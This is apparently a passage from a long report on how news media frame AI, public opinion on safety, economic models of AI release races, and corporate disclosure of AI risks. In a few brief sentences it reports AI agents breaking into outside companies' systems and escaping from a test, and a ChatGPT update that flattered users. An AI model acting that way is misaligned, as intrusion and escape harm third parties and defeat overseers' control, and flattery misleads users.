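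Researchers use programs as well as human coders because people cannot read tens of thousands of articles. Zai and colleagues tried both methods on the same newspapers and got very different results. The human coders attributed 62.6% of the frames to journalists and 3.2% to politicians, while the program attributed 14.6% of the voices to journalists and 32.8% to politicians. The program counted people whose names were the subject of a sentence, even if they expressed no view about AI, and it missed most reporters because they rarely name themselves.

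The program also rated most frames about progress as unfavourable to AI, while the coders found that they mostly favoured it. Its ratings depended largely on vocabulary, and a story praising software that detects tumours can be full of grim words.

### The race frame before ChatGPT

*Mainframes*, a study by the Georgetown research group CSET, examined how often the press presents AI as a contest in which countries or firms try to get ahead of each other. It covered more than 4,000 articles published by three news outlets between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles with this "competition frame" grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, which the researchers took as a sign that reporting had become more varied.

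Some people used the race frame to spur others to act, and some used it to criticise the idea of a race. Both uses were more common in Defense One, a military affairs site that publishes opinion and analysis, than in reports from the news agency Reuters. The Americans who most often used the frame to spur action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, then searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources, published between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI and looked for four frames in them:

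| Frame | What it describes | Uses, 2012 to 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Competition | a race between countries or companies | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | AI that replaces human labour | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI that creates great wealth | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer Robots | weapons that choose their own targets | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but it appeared in only about 1.4% of AI articles over the whole period. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four, and many were plain financial reports.

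The method probably missed many race stories because the researchers searched for terms such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. They would have missed a sentence like "Google hurried out a chatbot after OpenAI's success", which describes a race without using such terms.

The 1,702 uses of the competition frame also include publicity. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' announcements, accounts for 380 of them, and the similar services PRWeb and Business Wire account for another 129, so about three in ten uses came from press releases. Imbrie and colleagues combined rivalry between countries with rivalry between companies, although the latter affects launch dates more directly. Articles with this frame mentioned Google more often than any other organisation.

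Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, analysed 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Industry speakers consistently described AI as a journey that is also a race, while campaigners and academics used many different images. A reporter who quotes both sides will probably get one clear story from the companies and several competing ones from their critics.

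### More danger after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after it to study how coverage changed. In their results, the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold, though they give a tenfold rise in media attention in their abstract. Coverage grew much faster on some sites, including the five Indian ones.

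A program then labelled 49,120 sentences about AI according to the situations they described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger label rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% afterwards. Part of this rise probably came from longer discussions of AI, because the average article's mentions of it rose from 8.8 to 11.8, which gave more chances for a danger to come up. Danger labels as a share of all labels, a better measure, rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%.

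The coders found a larger change when they read 200 danger sentences from each period and judged whether each presented AI as the source of the danger, as neutral or as a protection. One coder judged AI to be the source in 35% of the sentences before the launch and 64% after it, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Multiplying the coders' average by the share of danger labels gives a rough estimate that descriptions of AI as dangerous rose from about 0.6% to 1.4% of all labels.

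Much of the change came from mentions of specific misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share of danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to about 3 in 10. The share of "warning" labels as much as tripled. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, so it covers the open letter asking for a pause and the first day after the statement on extinction. These warnings from famous people probably contributed to the rise, although Ryazanov and colleagues did not test for causes.

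Over a longer period, extinction was a minor theme. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that described harm from AI and sorted the harms into categories. Of these articles, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks such as privacy violations and discrimination. Existential risks, including extinction and loss of control, appeared in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of the whole sample.

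Critics of the pause letter feared that talk of doomsday would draw attention away from present harms. These figures suggest the press still wrote far more about jobs, deception and privacy. However, an average over almost three years could hide a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction dominated the news.

GPT-4o also made many mistakes when Allaham and colleagues tested it on 1,060 harms that two people had sorted into categories with near-perfect agreement (0.97). It put 155 of the harms in plainly wrong categories, and its F1 score across the categories was 0.60, where 1 is perfect. F1 is a kind of average of precision, the share of harms placed in a category that belonged there, and recall, the share of harms belonging in a category that were placed there.

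Allaham and colleagues reported only the six of twelve categories in which the model caught at least 70% of cases. They dropped the categories for AI governance, power and failures of the systems themselves, where a complaint that a company had released an AI model too soon would most naturally fall.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used seven broader categories, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90 on a test of 300 harms. This time, they kept a category for safety failures and limitations, which appeared in 20.0% of the American articles about harm, compared with 37.3% for socioeconomic and environmental harm and 31.1% for malicious use.

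When writing about safety failures, right-wing American outlets focused on the chance that AI might escape control or wipe out humanity, while left-wing ones focused on unreliable systems and guardrails that users could easily break. Allaham and colleagues base this contrast on a few examples. If it holds generally, both groups of readers learn that AI is unsafe, but only the left-wing stories direct their attention to the quality of a product that a company chose to release.

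### Who speaks in the stories

Zai and colleagues sampled one quality paper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The sample ran from November 2020 to less than two weeks before ChatGPT's launch. Of its 2,594 articles, 1,588 contained some interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied most of these interpretations. About 36% of the other speakers came from business, 31% from science and 9% from politics.

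Speakers from business and politics were the most enthusiastic about AI. Campaign groups, citizens and experts from outside science were the most critical, but the press quoted business speakers more often. Progress was the most common frame, at 35.5%, and ethics and morality was the rarest of the six main frames.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, looked more closely at how an article's tone relates to the people it cites. Three coders classified 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. They recorded whether each article emphasised AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. A university researcher who had helped to build the product counted as having a stake. Agreement between the coders generally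 exceeded 0.80.

| Whom the article cites | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| people with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

These large differences do not prove that the choice of speakers determines the tone, because a reporter who already plans a critical article will look for critics. Some reporters also supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% in The New York Times emphasised costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

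Launch stories are especially likely to rely on people with a stake in the product, because the company controls the announcement and outsiders have had little time to use the product. Former employees can correct this. They appeared in 32 of the articles Vicsek and colleagues studied, and 56% of those articles emphasised costs, so OpenAI's agreements with departing staff may also have made coverage more favourable.

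### Hype or caution

Researchers disagree about whether the press has hyped AI. João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen examined three newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. They found fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also tension and doubt, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. In contrast, Dodds, Mine and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hype in Journalism*, treat hype as a pervasive system that grows out of journalists' routines, digital platforms, the prestige of technical experts and the promises of technology leaders. The studies that examined articles covered different periods and outlets:

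| Study | Period | Outlets | Main finding on tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zai and colleagues | November 2020 to November 2022 | four quality papers and four tabloids | mostly favourable in the hand coding |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | three American quality dailies | 46% mostly benefits, 37% mostly costs, little hype |
| University of Manchester | June 2020 to September 2023 | The New York Times, De Volkskrant, Folha de S.Paulo | AI is inevitable but its course is uncertain |
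| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022 to May 2023 | 18 free news sites | more danger after ChatGPT |

Differences between outlets explain part of the conflict. The Wall Street Journal supplied 100 of Vicsek and colleagues' 208 articles, and 58% of its articles emphasised benefits. In the other two newspapers together, 46% of the articles emphasised costs and 34% benefits. Weighting the three newspapers equally would cut the lead for benefits from about 9 percentage points to less than 2. Readers of the business press and readers of The Washington Post could therefore have quite different impressions of how "the media" treated AI in the same year.

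The meaning of caution also changed between the periods. In 2021 and 2022, the main complaint in the three American dailies was that AI did not work well enough. Over half of the articles mentioned its shortcomings, and more expressed disappointment than grand hopes. After ChatGPT, people worried more about what others could do with AI that worked, such as commit fraud or cheat. A researcher coding articles by tone would record both complaints as negative, but the second gives readers a much stronger reason to want slower releases.

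"Hype" also has several meanings. Vicsek and colleagues count an article as hype only if it makes grandiose positive claims, and they call a period hype only if coverage is also growing. Critics of the pause letter applied the word to frightening stories, which they thought could exaggerate AI's powers as much as enthusiastic ones. In that sense, an increase in warnings can also be an increase in hype. The evidence is consistent with the press becoming much more interested in AI after 2022, and more worried about it, while continuing to give business speakers a prominent place.

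Magalhães and Smit found that all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable, even when they expressed concern about it. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for resistance. If readers think AI will arrive whatever anyone does, they have little reason to ask whether a company should have waited. Still, many journalists may have thought the companies were too powerful to stop, and Magalhães accepts that these companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid.

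### Speed against caution remains uncounted

None of these studies coded speed versus caution as a choice companies make. CSET's competition frame covers the pressure to hurry, but a reporter can describe a race without judging whether anyone should slow down. Ryazanov and colleagues' danger labels cover risk, but not whether more testing would have reduced it. Zai and colleagues used a single frame for regulation and responsibility, which combined calls for AI laws with calls for better digital education.

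These counts therefore don't show how often reporters presented a quick release as bold or as reckless. The shift from "panicking" to "choose speed" in headlines about Google between December 2022 and April 2023 is an impression from a few prominent articles. It is also unknown whether Anthropic's delays earned it more praise or more suspicion. None of the samples includes articles published after October 2024, so they miss the 2025 disputes over shortened tests and the 2026 break-ins.

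A study could fill this gap with existing methods. Coders would read the launch stories for a set of models and record whether each one mentions how long the company tested the model, whether it names a rival's release, whom it holds responsible for the timing and what remedy it suggests. These items correspond closely to Entman's elements of a frame, and two people could check a few hundred articles for them. A keyword search would work poorly, because writers can use a word like "rushed" to praise an engineering team or to condemn it.

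### What one article can change

A survey experiment published in Science Communication in 2025 measured how much a single article can change readers' views. In May 2024, the researchers randomly divided more than 3,000 American adults into three groups. One read an invented news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, work, public safety and education. Another read an article of similar length on the risks in the same areas. The control group read only a short definition of AI. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the control group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

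| Question | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support further development of AI? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | no clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand future problems before they release more AI? | no clear change | +0.31 |

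The last question comes closest to the choice between speed and caution. Respondents rated whether scientists ought to know every problem that AI could cause later before they bring out further applications. The average would rise by 0.31 if about 3 in 10 readers moved up one point and the rest didn't change. This is a modest change, but it came from one short article.

The article about risks had two to three times as much effect as the one about benefits. People may give more weight to threats than to promises, or the article about risks may have been better written or contained more information that was new to them. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because each article combined many arguments. The table also lists identical coefficients for the second and third questions, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

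The comparison with the control group has another weakness. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article, but the control group had no article to read. People in the reading groups may therefore have been more patient on average, and could have differed from the control group before they read anything. This matters less when comparing the two reading groups with each other, since the same rule applied to both.

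Length probably also matters. In an earlier American experiment, people read one sentence for or against AI. Support for developing it was 58% with no sentence, 59% after the favourable one and 55% after the unfavourable one. Most people who scroll past a headline read something closer to one sentence than to 400 words. In daily life, they also meet arguments from both sides. Neither experiment's figures show how long a change of opinion lasts.

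### Extinction stories and present harms

Critics claim that extinction stories distract readers from present harms, and according to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of Nature shared this worry. Counting articles cannot settle whether the critics are right. The claim matters for release decisions because people who worry only about a distant superintelligence might not complain much when a company releases a faulty product today.

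Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, another saw five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

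The existential headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe. They raised ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase was not statistically significant after correction.

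Hoes and Gilardi needed that correction because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real, testing each one at the usual 5% error rate would still produce three or four positive results by chance. The correction compensates by requiring stronger evidence from each test.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious immediate harms would be by 0.42 on a scale from 1 to 10, which just missed the 0.05 significance threshold after the correction (adjusted *p* = 0.051). The third experiment had 4,800 participants instead of 3,000, and its estimate was a small increase of 0.11 that could easily be chance. If the distraction were strong, it should have appeared again in the larger sample.

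People in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* similarly argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as job losses. Campaigners who want slower releases may therefore do better with stories about faulty products, although the Centre is not a neutral observer because it wants to influence how people campaign.

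The experiments are better evidence about individual readers than about politics. People can rate two dangers as serious at the same time, but parliaments have limited time and funders have limited money, so attention to extinction could still displace work on present harms even if no voter changed her mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, treats this question about institutions as open. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's results with a claim by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas have made documented harms less visible.

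### When people choose between innovation and safety

Opinion surveys can measure what people want, but the answers depend heavily on the choices offered. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They first asked, "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" The average answer in every country was above the middle of the scale.

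Respondents can support regulation in this question without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore added an experiment in which respondents saw pairs of invented regulatory proposals and had to pick the one they preferred. Each proposal aimed either to promote innovation or to ensure safety, relied on either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. A computer varied these features, so the researchers could calculate how much each one influenced people's choices.

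Safety had by far the largest effect. People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, or roughly 56% against 44%. These averages include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, which pull both figures toward 50%. If the computer drew the features independently, half of the pairs were like this, and about 62% of people chose the safety proposal when it faced an innovation proposal, since 56% is the average of 50% and 62%.

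The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China, the difference was too small to rule out chance. People who thought AI was risky or unpredictable favoured safety more strongly. The Science Communication experiment found that articles about risk made AI seem more dangerous, so such articles may also make readers more willing to give up some innovation, though none of these studies tested both steps together. Respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, and most people who decide when to release a model belong to that group.

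Lundgren and Tallberg asked about the aims of regulation in workplaces, policing and war. Somebody could prefer safety in all three and still want the newest chatbot next week. Other surveys measured related attitudes:

- Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used an American survey from 2023 that asked about slowing AI development and banning some advanced AI. They found broad support for regulation. People who trusted the government were more likely to support such measures, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to.
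- Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, asked American adults whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. The answer was one of several factors, along with experience of chatbots and trust in science, that went together with how worried people were about AI.
- University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026) covers 2,519 American adults surveyed in October 2025. They had mixed views and saw both risks and benefits, much as people had in the university's 2022 survey.

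Bullock and colleagues found that people who trust companies more tend to support regulation less, which complicates the race to the top. If a company earns trust by being cautious, the people who trust it may see less need for laws that would force its rivals to be cautious too. But the survey shows only a correlation, and people who dislike regulation may be more willing to trust companies in the first place.

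All of these surveys took place before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in July 2026, so support for putting safety first may well have grown since. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where opinion on regulation has responded strongly to dramatic events.

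## Whether caution costs or earns money

Survey respondents may prefer safety to innovation, but a company that delays a model still bears the cost of the delay. In the two-company game, hurrying was no longer worthwhile once the penalty for it was large enough, and the size of that penalty was invented. Formal models of AI races show what the penalty depends on. Company filings, share prices and safety rankings give some idea of whether anyone imposes such a penalty.

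### A race in which precautions slow a team down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

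A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a working AI gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. In return it accepts an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, which gives

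*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

and a disaster risk of 1 − *s*. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

With μ and enmity (*e*) both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. Teams take less care when they have more rivals because each extra rival makes a team less likely to win, and a team's carelessness does damage only if it wins. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take every precaution, while five run a 60% risk.

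Teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' abilities adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. The table gives the disaster risk at full enmity, calculated from the formulas for each case. A higher μ means ability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
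|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams generally mean more danger, but adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. A weak team that took risks is then unlikely to win a crowded race. At μ = 5 and *e* = ½, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five.

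All the teams in this model fear a disaster, but they cut safety anyway. The model has no customers and only one winner, so a careful team can't profit from its care. It probably exaggerates the pressure to cut safety at companies that release a new product to paying customers every few months.

Among the 2026 plans, the paper's result on knowledge somewhat supports Anthropic's redaction of details about how it speeds up its research, and counts somewhat against OpenAI's promise to publish figures on its models' progress. It does not count against embedded evaluators who report whether a company keeps its safeguards, because the knowledge that adds danger in the paper's model is about ability, not precautions.

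### A product that a company can withdraw

In a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, Choi and colleagues add profits, liability and the chance to withdraw a bad product. Two identical companies each have a new AI product and can either release it now or test it for one period first. The product is unsafe with probability λ. A safe product earns its company 1 per period if the other company isn't selling, and half that if both are. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe as soon as it goes on sale, and the company then pays *L* and withdraws it.

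If only one company releases early and its product is safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, after the other company enters. The number ρ measures how closely the safety of the two products is linked. At 1, they are safe or unsafe together, and at 0, the safety of one is independent of the safety of the other. The weight companies give to the second period is δ.

The clearest case is one where testing always catches an unsafe product and an untested release loses money on average, so that λ*L* is greater than 1 − λ. The two companies would then earn more in total if both waited. Both release early all the same if

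δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(*k* − ½) > λ*L* − (1 − λ)

In Choi and colleagues' model, the value of a head start is the weight of the second period, times the chance that both products are safe, times the extra market share. If this value is less than the expected loss from an untested release but more than half of it, each company will release early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. If the value is less than half the expected loss, both companies wait.

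With λ = 0.55, *L* = δ = 1 and *k* = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.10. The head start is worth 0.135 if the products are fully alike and 0.061 if they are unrelated. The table shows each company's earnings as a percentage of one period's profit from a safe product without a rival.

| Choice in the first period | Products fully alike (ρ = 1) | Products unrelated (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 22.5 each | 34.9 each |
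| Both release | 17.5 each | 29.9 each |
| One releases, the other tests | 26.0 for the early one, 9.0 for the other | 31.0 for the early one, 28.8 for the other |

When the products are alike, a company does better by releasing whether or not its rival does, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. When the products are unrelated, a company does better by releasing only if its rival releases too, so the companies could settle on both releasing or both holding back. Similar products make the race worse because a company whose product turns out to be safe can expect its rival to be in the market too, competing for the same customers. Most AI companies build on similar methods and data, so the left column, where products are alike, is probably closer to the truth.

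Competition does not always make companies release sooner. If tests are poor and the products are similar, each company may wait for the other to release first and reveal any danger, so both release later than would be best for them jointly. If the risk is high enough, no company releases early, whether or not it has a rival.

Poor tests can also lead a company to release early when it has no rival. With the same numbers, a lone company releases at once if its tests would catch fewer than about 82% of unsafe products, because a release reveals everything the tests might miss. This is a formal argument for iterative deployment, but it assumes the company can withdraw the product after one period without further harm, and it includes only the company's own losses. If the harm to society is large enough and both periods count equally, society does best when neither company releases early.

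To align the two interests, Choi and colleagues would set liability at *L* = *D* ÷ (1 + *C*), where *D* is the total harm and *C* is the benefit to customers as a multiple of the company's profit. If customers gain as much as the company earns, the company would pay for half of the harm because it collects half of the benefit.

Companies have a weak financial incentive to guard against rare disasters. At a 1% risk, an untested release loses money on average only if the company would have to pay more than 99 times one period's profit. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is large enough to wipe it out, any additional losses fall on others.

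Choi and colleagues also suggest public support for models with downloadable weights, which would shrink the advantage of being first. But they assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe product, and nobody can recall published weights. They leave out how much companies spend on safety, so their results concern the timing of a release and not the quality of the tests.

The value of a head start is hard to measure. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so releasing a model late costs it sales. But Google, which was late with Bard, had a model that beat OpenAI's on many benchmarks by November 2025. ChatGPT still kept its very large number of users. Being first seems to win lasting customers more reliably than a lasting technical lead.

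### What listed companies say they fear

Outside the model, *L* can include lost customer trust as well as liability. Companies listed in the United States must describe their most significant risks in a yearly filing, the 10-K, and British companies do something similar in their annual reports.

The American figures below cover the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They come from *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) and *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026), both by The Conference Board, a business think tank whose members are companies, except the 2024 figure, which comes from Fortune (2025). For Britain, Jaworski and Sutton's *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports.

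| Year | S&P 500 companies that disclose AI as a risk | British reports that mention AI risk | British reports that name a reputational or ethical AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 2021 | – | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 2022 | – | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 2023 | 12% | 9.8% | 3.4% |
| 2024 | 58% | 30.4% | 11.2% |
| 2025 | 72% by August, 83% by December | 41.2% | 15.9% |

In 2025, 38% of S&P 500 companies named reputation as an AI risk, more than named any other. The reasons they gave were ordinary failures. Forty-five companies cited AI projects that disappoint, 42 cited mistakes in consumer products, and 24 cited mishandling private data. In Britain, 35% to 39% of the reports that mention AI risk have named reputation or ethics each year since 2023. Those figures are rough because the program that classified the passages agreed only weakly with a human reader on which kind of risk each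 one described.

Many companies now mention AI risk in their filings, but some write little about it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 American filings and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They then read the filings of 50 companies closely. An average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks from AI, 8 on competition and 2 on reputation. None of the 50 companies, which included Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, disclosed dangerous AI capabilities as a risk. The largest technology companies tended to blame possible harm on other people's misuse of their models.

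These disclosures reflect fear or lawyers' caution, not losses. Jaworski and Sutton judged that only 4.3% of the British reports in 2025 discussed AI risk substantively, meaning that they described a specific danger and a concrete response to it. Across all years, they found four reports that described harm AI had already caused. Companies probably report most incidents elsewhere, if at all.

Most of these companies use AI rather than build it, so their fears are useful evidence about demand. A bank that worries about an embarrassing chatbot has a reason to pay for a reliable one, but that worry gives it much less reason to ask if the supplier tested whether the model would help someone with biological weapons.

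### What buyers do

Surveys of executives suggest the same thing. The Conference Board asked 130 of them, largely from listed American companies, which AI risks mattered most to their company. Cybersecurity and data breaches came first, at 58%, followed by privacy at 33%, operational problems at 28% and lawsuits at 27%. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* reports the bank's own survey of 200 executives in April 2026, in which 90% called data risks material and 56% ranked them first. Neither sponsor sells AI models, so neither had models of its own to promote. But both surveys measured what executives worry about, which is weaker evidence than what their companies buy.

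In Jaworski and Sutton's British reports for 2025, companies identified Microsoft as an AI supplier in 98, Google in 47, Amazon in 42 and OpenAI in 38. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are the big cloud providers, so many businesses may buy AI from a company they already use. Microsoft also kept selling Grok 4 despite its poor results in Microsoft's own tests, so the company evidently thought customers would still want it.

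Some customers punish caution, as Anthropic found with its biology filters. The Pentagon banned Anthropic over disagreements about AI safety, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP story published by NDTV. Few customers are larger than the Pentagon, though government contracts are unusual.

Share prices don't cleanly measure the penalty for a failure. Alphabet's shares fell after Bard's error and Anthropic's rose on the day its delay made news, but in both cases investors had other reasons to trade.

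Usage figures are slightly better evidence. ChatGPT kept gaining users after OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 break-ins, though the break-ins may have slowed its growth. By contrast, users soon noticed that an April 2025 update had made ChatGPT flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within the week.

### Grades for safety

If buyers cannot judge a company's safety work, an outside group could grade it for them. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has tried this with its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They relied on public material and a questionnaire for the companies.

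Anthropic scored highest in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 points (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both C), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). On the usual American scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a B− 2.7 and a C+ 2.3, Anthropic and OpenAI each just missed the next grade up. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company earned an A in any category, and the reviewers called the whole industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". In December 2025, all eight companies in the index got Ds and Fs in that category (Fortune, 2025).

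Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework does not suit companies that publish their models for anyone to download and modify. The objection is partly fair, because these companies cannot monitor how people use their models, but that is also a reason to expect them to test more before release. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the questionnaire, so their grades reflect secrecy as well as carelessness, and the reviewers could not fully separate the two.

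The scores also do not certify that a particular model is safe in use, as eWeek noted. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. Two weeks after the index came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. The reviewers could see how much testing OpenAI did but not a weakness in the test environment.

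The index is still the best public comparison of its kind, and customers could use it. But the gap between a C+ and a C gives them little reason to change supplier, and Microsoft's catalogue includes Grok despite an F.

### Safety that customers can see

Economists distinguish experience goods, whose quality buyers learn by using them, from credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. A chatbot is both. If a model gives a badly wrong answer in one conversation out of 1,000, a business with 10,000 conversations a month sees about ten such answers. If a rival's model makes half as many mistakes, the business can find out within a few months of trying it.

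Suppose the model also gives real help with a serious attack in one conversation out of a billion. The same business would see such a case about once in 8,300 years. If the rival's model were ten times as dangerous, the business would still see one only about every 830 years, so no single customer could tell the two models apart. But a service with a billion conversations a day would produce one such case a day on average.

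Whether customers reward caution depends as much on who would be harmed as on who can observe a supplier's precautions. Executives cannot inspect a supplier's data security, but they rank it as their top worry because a breach would hurt their own company. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly harm people with no connection to the supplier or the customer. The Toulouse model represents this difference as the gap between *L* and *D*.

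| Danger | Can a customer notice it? | Who bears most of the harm? | Does the market pay for caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, rude or embarrassing answers | yes, in ordinary use | the customer | yes |
| Leaks of confidential data | usually only after a breach | the customer and the people in the data | probably |
| Help with weapons or hacking | almost never | strangers | little, and needless refusals lose sales |
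| Agents that escape control | rarely | strangers | little so far |

The last column is a judgement based on patchy evidence, and the second row is the least certain. That row matters because it suggests that customers might pay for safety they cannot see if the harm would fall on them and they trusted somebody to check it.

Companies can therefore expect to earn money from testing that makes a product accurate, polite and secure. This testing does little to prevent rare disasters, and may even hide the risk of them, since customers have less reason to ask about it when a model is pleasant and reliable. The delays that cost Anthropic most, such as the one for Mythos, concerned dangers that few of its customers would ever have faced. The strongest case that these delays helped Anthropic is in recruiting, because the people it wants to hire understand the risks better than customers do.

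Governments can immediately make a hidden danger expensive for a company. On 12 June 2026 the American government blocked Anthropic from offering Mythos to foreigners on national security grounds, and it lifted the ban on 30 June. Anthropic bore that cost, though it had just kept such a model from the public for nine weeks.
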